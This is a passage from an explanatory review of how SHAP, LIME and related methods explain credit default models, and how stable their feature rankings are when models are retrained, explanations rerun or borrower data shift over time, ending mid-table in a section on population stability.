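The simplest neural credit models take a table with one row per applicant, as boosted trees do. Before training, the lender puts the numerical features on a common scale and turns each category into yes/no columns, so housing status might become one column for renting, one for owning and one for a mortgage. SHAP then gives each column its own attribution, so an analyst has to add up the three housing attributions to see what housing status contributed.

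Networks can also process sequences. A monthly history might hold two years of balances, limits and payment statuses, while a transaction record lists every card purchase and salary payment. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, an online textbook chapter, says transaction streams and mortgage histories helped bring networks back into credit scoring. Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network), process a sequence one step at a time and update a running summary. Transformers compare all the steps with each other at once.

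Many models never receive the sequence itself. Tan (2026) explains in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* that credit bureaus condense 24-month histories into columns such as average utilisation or the number of months over the limit. Boosted trees can use those columns as easily as networks can.

### Networks against boosted trees

Boosted trees have usually outperformed neural networks on tabular credit data. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained both on 32,581 loan applications, and XGBoost outperformed every network they tried. Ye and Chen (2025), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, found that a network did best on loans from Prosper, an American peer-to-peer lender, but they compared it only with a logistic regression and a random forest.

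Pretrained networks now slightly outperform boosted trees at predicting default. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 default datasets. The pretrained network TabPFN-3 had the highest mean AUC, 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best boosted-tree model. CatBoost still beat every network trained only on the lender's own data.

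TabPFN-3 is trained once, on a vast number of artificial tables. A lender then gives it past loans with known outcomes alongside the new applicants, and it predicts each applicant's probability of default without changing its weights. This helps most when data are scarce. With 750 loans, TabPFN-3 reached an AUC of 0.700, compared with 0.677 for CatBoost, but with 30,000 loans the scores were closer, at 0.763 and 0.754. TabPFN-3 also underestimated the default rate in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, so a lender would need to recalibrate it before relying on its probabilities.

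Such a network's prediction depends on the past loans supplied with the application, so different loans could change an applicant's attributions even if the network stays the same. Baesens and colleagues leave open how stable the attributions are when the loans change. They also ask whether the attributions reflect the lender's borrowers or patterns learned from the artificial tables.

For sequence data, how much a neural network improves on boosted trees depends on which columns the trees can already use. Tan tested features learned by a recurrent network on five large credit datasets. The features added nothing when the trees could use a large, unrestricted set of hand-made columns, and helped most when governance rules allowed only a few auditable summaries.

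### Explainers built for networks

KernelSHAP and LIME work even on a network that a lender has bought and can't inspect. DeepSHAP and gradient-based SHAP use the network's internal workings, which makes them much faster.

Lundberg and Lee proposed DeepSHAP in their original SHAP paper, and the SHAP software calls it DeepExplainer. For one applicant and one reference, it works like this:

1. Run both records through the network and note the value of every unit.
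2. For each unit, divide the change in its output between the two runs by the change in its input.
3. Working backwards from the prediction, combine these ratios with the network's weights to get one multiplier per feature.
4. Multiply each feature's multiplier by the difference between the applicant's value and the reference's.

DeepSHAP averages the results when it uses several references. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average reference prediction, but they equal Shapley values only if dividing each unit's change in proportion to its inputs gives the Shapley split. Like path-dependent TreeSHAP, DeepSHAP has the weakness that its attributions depend on how the model is built, so two networks that always make the same predictions can get different attributions.

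Gradient-based SHAP, or GradientExplainer, moves in a straight line from the reference r to the applicant x and measures how steeply the prediction responds to each feature along the way:

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ ], with the slope taken at r + α(x − r)

The method averages over the references and over values of α between 0 and 1. It needs a model whose output changes smoothly, or at least without jumps, which rules out trees. It also runs the network on blended records, which can describe impossible applicants, such as one halfway between a tenant and an owner.

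A small network shows how these methods can differ from the Shapley value. Suppose it computes the log-odds of default, apart from a constant, as max(0, u + l − 1) + 0.6h, where u measures utilisation, l late payments and h a short credit history. All three are zero for the reference, and the applicant has u = 2, l = 1 and h = 1.

| Feature | Exact Shapley value | DeepSHAP and gradient-based SHAP |
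|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Late payments | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Short history | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Utilisation alone adds 1, late payments alone add nothing, and together they add 2, so their Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5. DeepSHAP splits the 2 in proportion to the inputs, 2 and 1, which gives about 1.33 and 0.67. The gradient method gives the same values because both slopes are 0 for the first third of the line and 1 for the rest. Late payments therefore rank second under these two methods and third under KernelSHAP, which returns the exact Shapley values when it uses every set of features.

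*Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable* (2025), a presentation by the American credit-scoring company FICO, criticises LIME and similar methods for not using a network's internals. It argues that lenders need to understand the network's hidden features and should give no more than three or four reasons per score. But a method doesn't need the internals to find which inputs change a score, and in the example above, only the method that doesn't use them gives the exact Shapley values.

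### Explaining a sequence of months

A network that reads 10 features over 24 months has 240 inputs, and each explainer gives every input an attribution. KernelSHAP and LIME change the months separately, which creates impossible histories. For example, KernelSHAP might combine an applicant's May, when she was 60 days late, with a reference borrower's April, when nothing was overdue. Gradient-based SHAP blends whole histories, so it may run the network on a borrower who is half a payment late. DeepSHAP runs the network only on real histories, but it still divides the prediction among the months by its proportional rule. An LSTM also multiplies signals together, so DeepSHAP needs a further rule for dividing a product.

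An analyst can reduce the number of sets KernelSHAP has to consider by treating all 24 months of a feature as one block. This leaves 10 blocks and 1,024 possible sets, and keeps each payment history intact, but the explanation no longer shows which months mattered. Grouping the inputs by month instead shows which months mattered, but not which features.

Monthly attributions can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a network adds 2 × (utilisation now − utilisation a year ago) to the log-odds of default. An applicant's utilisation rose from 30% to 80%, while the reference stayed at 50%. SHAP gives her current utilisation +0.6 and last year's +0.4. Both values are correct, but the second makes low utilisation look like a risk, when the increase is what raised her predicted risk.

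Tan's recurrent network rules out such effects by design. In its basic form, it keeps two running figures for a monthly series x, such as utilisation:

eₜ = αeₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ)

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

The first figure is a fading total of past exposure, and the second records the worst month so far. If α is 0.9, a month from a year ago counts 28% as much in the first figure as the current month. The functions g₁ and g₂ never fall as x rises, and the final score never falls as the two figures rise, so higher utilisation in any month can't lower the predicted risk. An explanation can then refer to two meaningful quantities instead of 24 separate months. However, the network can't use trends or the time since the last late payment, which are informative but break this rule.

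The conference abstract *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability* (2021) reports that SHAP and integrated gradients, the method that gradient-based SHAP extends, produced nonsensical explanations for every unconstrained network and sensible ones for constrained networks. The nonsensical explanations may still have been accurate. If a network predicts lower default risk for borrowers with more late payments, an accurate explanation of it will look nonsensical.

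Research on turning monthly histories into reasons for a refusal has just begun. Sudjianto and Burakov cite a September 2026 working manuscript, by Sudjianto alone, on adverse action reasons for neural models with monthly histories. According to its subtitle, it covers interpretable temporal features, comparisons with applicants who passed, and exact checks of the attributions. Sudjianto and Burakov's own paper uses boosted trees, and its simulated credit records don't fully reproduce monthly histories.

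### The Banco de España study

*Unwrapping Black-Box Models* (Tejero, 2022), a study at Spain's central bank, tested several explanation tools on a neural network trained on real mortgages. The data covered 3,184,956 loans in the bank's credit register in January 2018, and the task was to predict which would be in default a year later. Only 0.61% of the loans, about 19,400, were in default by then. The network used 19 features describing the loan and the borrower, and had two hidden layers of 128 units and 24,577 parameters. Its AUC was 0.90.

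Besides LIME and SHAP, Tejero used three kinds of plot. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows how one borrower's prediction changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. A partial dependence plot averages these curves over all borrowers. An accumulated local effects plot is built from small changes to the feature, applied only to borrowers whose values are already close by, which avoids most impossible records.

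For age, the partial dependence and local effects plots matched each other and actual default rates, although some borrowers' ICE curves had a different shape. For the initial and remaining mortgage amounts, the two plots matched each other but didn't show the rises and falls in actual default rates across loan sizes. Tejero suspected that the strong link between the two amounts caused this mismatch, but plotting them jointly didn't show whether it did. The mismatch isn't necessarily an error, since people with large and small mortgages differ in many other ways that affect their default rates.

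LIME gave nearly the same results on repeated runs. Over 1,000 runs on one prediction, the coefficient for loan status averaged −0.280 with a standard deviation of 0.018. The results varied more with LIME's settings. LIME can sort numerical features into bands before fitting its line, and in one explanation age ranked third with four bands, fell out of the top ten with ten bands, and ranked fifth with none. Changing the number of features LIME was set to return changed everything in the ranking except the top two, apparently because the software uses a different selection method for more than six features. Kernel width made little difference.

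For SHAP, Tejero used the permutation explainer, which adds features one by one in random orders and works on any model. He explained one prediction 20 times with a fixed reference sample of 4,000 borrowers. Loan origination ranked first, with an average attribution of −0.045, and province second, with 0.036. With a fixed sample of 1,000, province ranked first, with 0.050, and loan origination second, with −0.043. Single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.01, which is more than the difference in absolute size between the two features' attributions, so one run could easily rank them in either order.

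Tejero then compared LIME and SHAP over 4,000 borrowers, along with two measures of predictive power. His scores give these ranks among the 19 features:

| Feature | Predictive power alone | Accuracy lost without it | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous default | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loan status | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Age | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Province | 13 | 9 | 8 | 3 |

Tejero concluded that SHAP had missed a very relevant feature, loan status. He thought that related features, missing values and the many categories in the data had made the tools perform worse. Another possible cause is that SHAP and LIME measure different things. Suppose 98% of borrowers are up to date and being behind adds 2.0 to the log-odds. Each up-to-date borrower gets a SHAP value of only −0.04, because she barely differs from the average, and the mean absolute value across all borrowers is about 0.08. LIME's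 coefficient compares being behind with being up to date, so its size is 2.0 for every borrower. Tejero doesn't report how common each loan status was, so the study can't show how much of the gap this explains. Previous default ranked first on both methods, which suggests that rarity alone doesn't lower a feature's SHAP ranking.

LIME and SHAP agreed more on the direction of a feature's effect than on its rank. In the two individual cases that Tejero compared in detail, both tools showed the same direction of effect for the features they had in common. But in one case LIME's top feature, previous default, was missing from SHAP's main features, as was loan status in the other. Tejero found the tools useful but warned that combining their results takes work and may not lead to a full understanding of the model.

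### Different explainers on the same network

Tejero didn't test DeepSHAP or gradient-based SHAP. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) compared DeepSHAP with KernelSHAP on one LSTM, using 200 observations. The Spearman correlation between their feature rankings was 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The LSTM detected online payment fraud, not loan default, so the figure may not hold for credit default models. Some of the disagreement may also come from sampling noise in KernelSHAP.

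The closest evidence from credit comes from changing the reference sample while keeping the explainer fixed. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on a transformer trained on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset with ten features, and drew 100 new references each time. For the same applicant, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset, the usual top feature ranked first about 96% of the time.

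A common remedy is to replace the random references with a few typical borrowers found by k-means clustering. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, this made repeated runs agree much more closely. But on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features often differed from those obtained with the full training data as the reference. The difference exceeded a randomised benchmark in 78% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the type of model. Clustering changes the borrowers used for comparison, so the ranking can be stable and still differ from the one the lender meant to compute.

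Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP with LIME on a model that combines four boosted-tree models with a neural network. Because DeepSHAP can't handle the trees, they used the permutation explainer on the whole system. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, with a Kendall correlation of 0.43. This means the two rankings put 20 of the 28 possible pairs of shared features in the same order. The SHAP ranking came from 100 applicants and the LIME ranking from 50, which may account for some of the difference.

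SHAP explainers can agree much more closely on tree-based models. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP ranked the same ten features highest for a tree-based model of the German Credit data, with seven of them in the same positions. LIME's top ten included only six of those features.

Most studies of explanation stability in credit use boosted trees, including *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), which compares 100 retrained models, and Visani and colleagues' work on LIME. Their results may not hold for networks. TreeSHAP adds no sampling noise when the reference data stay fixed, but KernelSHAP usually does. Networks also start training from random weights, so two networks trained on the same loans can differ.

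Uddin and Aziz measured how well feature rankings agreed across 30 resampled sets of transactions, on a scale from 0 to 1. XGBoost with TreeSHAP scored 0.99, and the LSTM with DeepSHAP scored 0.50. Because both the model and the explainer changed, the comparison can't show which caused the difference. For default models that use monthly payment histories, it remains unknown how often retraining would change the top features or the months that appear to matter most.

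## Stability of rankings when the model is retrained or the explanation repeated

A lender that retrains its default model on the same loans, or reruns the explanation, can get a different feature ranking. How much this matters depends on where in the ranking the change occurs and what caused it. Changes caused by the explainer's random sampling are errors that more samples can reduce, but a ranking that changes after retraining may accurately describe a different model.

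### Sources of change

LIME and KernelSHAP can rank features differently when rerun on the same model, because they rely on random sampling. TreeSHAP rankings don't vary in this way if the reference data is fixed.

Training also involves chance. The random seed, a number that starts the software's random number generator, determines a neural network's initial weights. In boosted trees, it determines which loans and features each tree can use, if the lender limits each tree to a random share of them. Two models trained on the same loans with different seeds therefore differ slightly.

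The training loans are themselves only a sample, and another sample from the same population would produce another model. (When a lender retrains on newer loans, the population may also have changed, which is a separate problem.)

A lender has to vary one of these sources and hold the others fixed to tell them apart. Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for the model and the explainer. On German Credit (about 1,000 loans), changing the model seed generally altered SHAP explanations more than changing the explainer seed. On Give Me Some Credit (45,000 records used), the explainer seed mattered more. This is plausible because models trained on more data differ less from one another, while the explainer still compared each applicant with only 100 references. A lender with a large dataset may therefore gain more from using a larger reference group than from trying to stabilise training.

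### Measures of agreement

Suppose a lender trains the same model with three seeds and gets these average attributions, with ranks in brackets:

| Feature | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 0.50 (1) | 0.46 (1) | 0.54 (1) |
| Late payments | 0.40 (2) | 0.38 (2) | 0.42 (2) |
| Length of history | 0.11 (3) | 0.09 (5) | 0.10 (4) |
| Income | 0.10 (4) | 0.11 (3) | 0.09 (5) |
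| Recent applications | 0.09 (5) | 0.10 (4) | 0.11 (3) |

Some measures compare two rankings at a time:

- Spearman's correlation uses the difference d between a feature's two ranks: ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of features. Between A and B, one feature moves two places and two features move one place, so Σd² is 6 and ρ is 0.70.
- Kendall's tau counts pairs of features. A and B put 8 of the 10 pairs in the same order and 2 in opposite orders, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.60.
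- Top-k Jaccard overlap divides the number of features in both top-k lists by the number in either. The top threes of A and B share two features out of four, which gives 0.50. Some studies divide by k instead, which gives 0.67.
- Rank-biased overlap averages the overlap at every depth of the list and gives more weight to the top. With the weights that Hwang and colleagues use, A and B score 0.93.

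Other measures cover any number of runs:

- Kendall's W is 12S / (m²(n³ − n)), where m is the number of rankings. S measures how far the features' rank totals lie from their mean, in squared differences. Here the totals are 3, 6, 12, 12 and 12, so S is 72 and W is 0.80. Identical rankings give 1, and many random ones give a value close to 0.
- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a feature's attribution across runs, divided by its mean. It is 8% for utilisation and 10% for length of history.
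- Sequential rank agreement takes the variance of each feature's rank across runs and averages it over the features that reach the top d in at least one run. Despite the name, higher values mean less agreement. It is 0 for the top two and 0.6 for the top three, because all five features reach the top three at least once.

These measures differ widely for the same models. W is 0.80 across all five features, but 1 for the top two and 0 for the other three, whose order changes every time. The attributions themselves hardly change. Utilisation's attribution varies almost as much, proportionally, as that of length of history, but utilisation stays first because it is well ahead. The bottom three are only 0.01 apart, so small changes are enough to reorder them.

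Hwang and colleagues found the same contrast in their tests on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. When they measured the distance between attribution values, almost no pair of runs differed by more than a randomised benchmark. When they measured overlap among the top three features, 49% of pairs for a transformer model differed by more than the benchmark. A lender that reports only the top few reasons needs a stability measure that covers those reasons.

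### Repeating the explanation on a fixed model

In 2020, Visani and colleagues proposed two indices for checking whether repeated LIME runs agree. The Variables Stability Index is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over pairs of runs. If each run selects seven features and two runs share five, that pair scores 71%. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the 95% confidence intervals for the selected features' coefficients overlap between runs.

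One study tested LIME on boosted trees trained on Italian loan applications, about 3% of which went bad. For one good payer, ten runs with suitable settings gave consistent explanations, in which the credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid instalments ranked highest. With a poorly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty, the explanation changed from run to run, so the instability came from the settings as well as the sampling.

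The coefficient index can be high even when LIME's coefficients differ a lot between runs. When LIME uses few artificial applicants, its coefficients are imprecise, so their confidence intervals are wide and overlap easily, which raises the index.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, present a test for the ranks themselves. A SHAP attribution estimated by sampling has a standard error, so the feature ranked first may be ahead only by chance. The test checks whether that feature's lead over every other feature is too large to be due to sampling error, and it corrects for having selected the feature because it ranked first. If the feature passes, the test moves on to the second, and so on until one fails.

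Goldwasser and Hooker applied the test to a neural network trained on German Credit and ran SHAP 50 times for each of 30 applicants. For more than a quarter of the applicants, they couldn't verify even the top feature at the 5% error level. Allowing a 20% error rate raised the median number of verified ranks from one to two.

For one of their sampling methods, they also give an approximate formula for the number of samples needed to separate two features:

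n = (z / (φ₁ − φ₂))² × (s₁² + s₂²)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the two attributions, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the individual samples used to estimate them, and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. If the attributions are 0.50 and 0.45 and both standard deviations are 0.5, each feature needs about 770 samples. Halving the gap raises this to about 3,070. When two attributions are nearly equal, reporting a tie may be more sensible than continuing to sample.

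A failed test means the lender hasn't drawn enough samples to be sure of the top feature, though that feature may still be right. Passing the test verifies the ranking only for that model and its reference group, so another training run could still produce a model with a different top feature.

Hwang and colleagues found that explanations need checking even when the model is confident. For applicants with predicted probabilities below 10% or above 90%, repeated rankings could differ as much as in their randomised benchmark. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several types of model gave less consistent explanations for these applicants than for those near 50%. This may be because the attributions were small and close together, so slight sampling errors reordered them.

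### A hundred models of the same card accounts

In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang tested how the training seed affects feature rankings, using data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts from April to September 2005. They trained 100 XGBoost models, identical except for the seed, to predict which accounts would default in October, as 22% did. The seed determined which random 80% of the training accounts and 80% of the features each tree could use. They then ranked the features in each model by mean absolute SHAP value, calculated with TreeSHAP.

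The 100 models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. This narrow range suggests that they all used the same training and test accounts, because the AUC would probably have varied more across different test sets of 6,000 accounts. The differences in ranking therefore seem to come almost entirely from the training seed.

Across all 79 features, W was 0.98. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in September ranked second in 93. But one mid-ranked feature, which marks accounts that used revolving credit in August, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

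In the journal version, Lin and Wang also report W separately for the top five features (0.93) and for six features of middling importance (0.34). They chose the six whose ranks varied most, so 0.34 describes the least stable features rather than typical mid-ranked ones. Both values were statistically significant, but the test only rules out a completely random order.

W can be so high overall because it measures how far features move relative to the length of the whole list. The ranks from 1 to 79 have a variance of 520, and 1 − W is the share of this variance that comes from features changing places between models. The unrounded W was 0.9775, so the share is 2.25%, or a variance of about 12, which corresponds to a typical movement of about 3.4 places per feature. That is small in a list of 79, but it can easily decide whether a feature makes the top four.

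How Lin and Wang prepared the data also affects the result. They began with 23 variables and turned each category, such as each repayment status in August, into a yes/no column. More than 30 of the 79 resulting columns each apply to fewer than 1% of accounts. The column for an eight-month delay in April applies to two accounts, and it ranked last in all 100 models.

Columns that the models don't use add to the apparent agreement between rankings. Their attributions are all zero, and sorting software often puts ties in the same order every time, so their ranks can look perfectly stable without reflecting any difference in importance. The column for a seven-month delay in April, for example, ranked 78th in 99 models and 54th in the other, as would happen if the 99 models ignored it.

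Splitting categories into separate columns can also make a useful variable look unstable. About half the accounts used revolving credit each month, and many of them probably did so for several months in a row. If the random subset of columns given to a tree omits August, the tree can use July or September instead with little loss of accuracy. The three columns then swap ranks from model to model, even if repayment history matters just as much overall. Adding up the attributions of related columns before ranking would show how much of the movement comes from this splitting.

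Pratama and Tseng saw a similar pattern across the five models in their combined system. Pairs of models shared an average of 8.6 of their top ten features, and loan grade and loan-to-income ratio ranked in the top three for all five. Attributions varied most for rare categories, such as loans to fund a business venture, which had a coefficient of variation of 83%.

Lin and Wang studied only global rankings, using one dataset and one type of model. A feature that ranks 30th on average can still be the main reason for one applicant's score, so individual explanations could be less stable than the global ranking suggests. They advise lenders to be extra cautious about giving mid-ranked features as reasons for a refusal.

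Feature rankings may be less stable across training seeds for neural networks than for boosted trees, though the clearest comparison comes from outside credit. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared models with 47 features across 20 seeds. The top-five lists from two runs had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.38 for a basic neural network. Two boosted-tree models therefore typically shared four or five of their top five features, while two networks shared about three.

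### New training data and rare defaults

Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, changed the training loans as well. They compared ordinary models with cost-sensitive ones, which weight each error by the money at stake, so a missed default on a £20,000 loan counts ten times as much as one on a £2,000 loan.

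The study used four public credit datasets and four types of model: logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost and a neural network. For each of eight default rates between 1% and 30%, the researchers drew 25 training sets of the same size and trained every model on each. They used both SHAP and LIME to explain the predictions for the same 300 applicants every time. The training loans and the explainer's samples both changed in each round, so the results show the total instability but not how much came from each source.

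SHAP values and LIME coefficients both varied more for cost-sensitive models than for ordinary models, on all four datasets and at every default rate. The rankings mostly varied more too, but on the smallest dataset, South German Credit, the difference in LIME rankings was not consistently significant. Ballegeer and colleagues suggest that cost-sensitive models are less stable because they learn from the distribution of costs as well as the pattern of defaults, and a few very expensive loans can have a large influence.

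Compared with predicting the average default rate for every borrower, the ordinary XGBoost model reduced the expected cost of errors by 29%, and the cost-sensitive version reduced it by 55%. But the cost-sensitive version was worse at ordering borrowers by risk, with an average AUC of 0.80 against 0.84 for the ordinary model.

Explanations also became less stable as defaults became rarer, especially below a default rate of about 5%. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan had reported the same for random forests and XGBoost in 2024. But on Give Me Some Credit, where the actual default rate is 6.7%, attributions also became less stable when the researchers raised the rate to 25% or more. On two other datasets, SHAP rankings didn't become steadily less stable as defaults became rarer.

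The small training sets limit what these results can show about large lenders. Because the total number of loans stayed fixed, a lower default rate also meant fewer defaults. South German Credit has only 1,000 loans, so at a rate of 1% the models had at most ten defaults to learn from. The Spanish mortgage data that Tejero used had an even lower default rate, but about 19,400 defaults. These results can't show whether explanations would be unstable in a dataset like that, because the study didn't vary the default rate and the number of defaults separately.

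In *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*, Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck propose a standard test that would make such results easier to compare. The test alters the data and measures how stable global and individual explanations are, using metrics such as sequential rank agreement and the coefficient of variation. They conclude in their conference abstract that good predictions alone don't make a model reliable, but they give no figures there.

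### Small errors in an applicant's data

Even with a fixed model, an explanation may change when the applicant's details change slightly, for example because she rounds her income. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a Credibility Index for this. They add random noise of about 3% to an applicant's numerical features 20 times, explain each altered record, and calculate:

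index = 1 − (average change in attributions / size of the original attributions)

Both quantities are weighted averages in which a feature's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. With 20 features, the top five carry 64% of the weight. A score of 1 means that the attributions didn't change at all, and the index counts any negative result as 0. On German Credit, the average scores for 100 applicants were:

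| Model | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| CatBoost | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| LightGBM | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.65 |

LIME's lower scores are partly due to its sampling noise, since each altered record needs a new LIME run. The SHAP scores come from TreeSHAP, which has no sampling noise.

The test is mild. It leaves the 13 categorical features in German Credit unchanged. According to the published algorithm, it standardises the other seven features, so that an average value becomes zero, and then adds noise proportional to the standardised value. An applicant with a loan of nearly average size therefore gets almost no noise in that feature.

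Văduva and colleagues point out that the index partly measures how smoothly the model responds to its inputs. If the prediction barely moves when the data change, the attributions usually barely move either. The index's correlation with the stability of the prediction was 0.72 for random forests and between 0.33 and 0.44 for the three boosted-tree models, so the index adds more information for the boosted-tree models.

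The same study also tested SMOTE, which balances a training set by adding artificial cases of the rarer outcome. On German Credit, it changed the SHAP scores by no more than 0.03. On a dataset about employees leaving their jobs, where the outcome was rarer, it reduced LightGBM's score from 0.94 to 0.70. A lender that uses SMOTE should therefore recheck its explanations afterwards.

### A stable explanation can be wrong

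Stability measures compare explanations with one another, not with the model, so even a perfect score can't show that an explanation is faithful to the model. For example, an explainer that always ranked the features alphabetically would get a perfect W for any set of models.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP and SHAP with references chosen by clustering can both give repeatable but misleading rankings. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that their indices for LIME measure whether runs agree, and that the runs may still agree on an explanation that describes the model poorly.

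Lin and Wang recommend combining rankings from retrained models as more robust. A combined ranking would be useful to a developer who wants to know which features XGBoost models generally rely on in a dataset. But a lender uses one particular model to decide whether to refuse an applicant. If that model relies heavily on a feature that the others mostly ignore, the combined ranking will understate the feature's role in the decision.

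When only the explainer's sampling changes between runs, disagreement is stronger evidence that a ranking is wrong than agreement is that it is right. For a given model, applicant, reference group and way of removing features, each feature has exactly one Shapley value. If two runs rank the same two features in opposite orders, at least one run is wrong, unless the true values are tied. After retraining, two different rankings can both be right because they describe different models.

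### Equally accurate models that work differently

Many different models can fit the same data about equally well, and they may rely on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss, or prediction error, is within a chosen tolerance of that of the best model. Lin and Wang's 100 models are an example if a lender regards a difference of 0.007 in AUC as negligible.

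Suppose 95% of borrowers have either both a recent late payment and an unarranged overdraft or neither. One model adds 1.0 to the log-odds of default for a late payment and ignores overdrafts. Another adds 1.0 for an overdraft and ignores late payments. The two models are equally accurate if borrowers with only a late payment are as numerous as borrowers with only an overdraft and default equally often. The models also give the same prediction for an applicant with both problems, but SHAP with independent draws correctly attributes it to the late payment in the first model and to the overdraft in the second.

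*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) uses 10,000 simulated credit scores that follow a known formula. By average effect on the score, the true order of importance is credit inquiries (37.5 points), length of history (31.25), utilisation (25) and late payments (24). Several models predicted the scores with low error, but their SHAP values differed, and sometimes so did the order of the features. Utilisation and late payments are only one point apart, so a small error in a model is enough to swap them. The resulting ranking can still describe that model correctly even though it doesn't match the formula.

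*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings from models that made the same predictions. The Spearman correlation between rankings was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. One reason is that a linear model can't represent how one feature's effect depends on another feature, so it has to approximate that effect.

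In that study, "the same predictions" means the same yes-or-no classifications. Two models can both classify an applicant as a likely defaulter even if one gives her a 55% probability of default and the other 90%. If two models gave the same probability for every possible applicant, SHAP with independent draws and the same references would give them identical attributions. The disagreements may therefore reflect real differences between the models, and don't by themselves show a fault in SHAP.

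A lender can account for these differences by reporting a range of importance for each feature. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) describes one such measure, model class reliance, which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed in 2019. It shows how much a feature's importance varies within a class of models. If utilisation has an importance of at least 0.2 in every accurate model of a given type, then every accurate model of that type relies on it. A range that starts at zero for overdrafts means that at least one accurate model does not use them.

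In the example with late payments and overdrafts, the random seed could determine which of the two models the lender gets, and so which reason a refused applicant receives. The reason would be true of the model used, but an equally accurate model would have led to a different one. The seed could also determine whether the few borrowers with only one of the two problems get the loan. A lender that finds two such models can't choose between them on accuracy, but it can consider which feature has more reliable data or is easier for applicants to correct.

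## Stability of rankings over time

A feature ranking can change over time because the lender's applicants change, the economy changes, or the lender replaces its model. But a ranking can also stay the same while the applicants or the default rate change a great deal, so a ranking alone is a poor way to monitor a model.

### Fixed and retrained models

A lender can track a ranking over time in two ways. In a fixed-model design, it keeps one model and explains that model's predictions for each new group of applicants, so only changes in the data can change the ranking. In a retrained design, it trains and explains a new model each period, so the ranking also reflects what the new model has learned.

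Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, ran both designs on the same data. The study concerns card fraud, not loan default, and the two years of transactions are synthetic. For the fixed design, Wu trained XGBoost on the first three months and explained each of the next 21. For the retrained design, Wu trained a new model every month on all the data so far. Each month's ranking used the mean absolute SHAP values of up to 2,000 transactions. The lowest Kendall's tau between any month's ranking and the first was:

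| Transactions explained | Fixed model | Retrained monthly |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Actual fraud | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Across all transactions, about 1.5% of feature pairs changed order when the model was fixed and 14.5% when it was retrained, so retraining changed the ranking much more than new data did. Some of the retraining effect may be because the first models had only a few months of data to learn from. Wu also used path-dependent TreeSHAP, which takes its reference from the training data, so each retraining changed the reference too. The study reports no confidence bands.

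With the fixed model, the feature ranking changed more for fraud cases than for all transactions. Sampling noise probably explains part of this, since each month had only 258 to 592 fraud cases. Still, a lender could track refused applicants separately, in case the feature ranking for them changes more than the overall one.

### A steady ranking on changing data

In *CredWise*, Tiwari (2026) trained XGBoost on 1.12 million Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016, then explained this fixed model's predictions for loans made in 2017 and 2018. The Spearman correlation between the two years' feature-importance rankings was 0.996. With 18 features, only two pairs of neighbouring features swapped places. The two top-ten lists shared nine features, so one of the swaps was between tenth and eleventh place.

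The borrowers changed much more than the ranking, especially in their credit utilisation. Tiwari measured this with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of applicants in each band of a feature when the lender built the model, qⱼ, with the share now, pⱼ:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Identical shares give zero. du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the usual rule of thumb: a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Compared with the training years, utilisation had a PSI of 0.10 in 2017 and 0.33 in 2018. A shift of roughly that size might look like this:

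| Utilisation | When built | Now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 50% | 25% | 0.173 |
| 30% to 70% | 30% | 35% | 0.008 |
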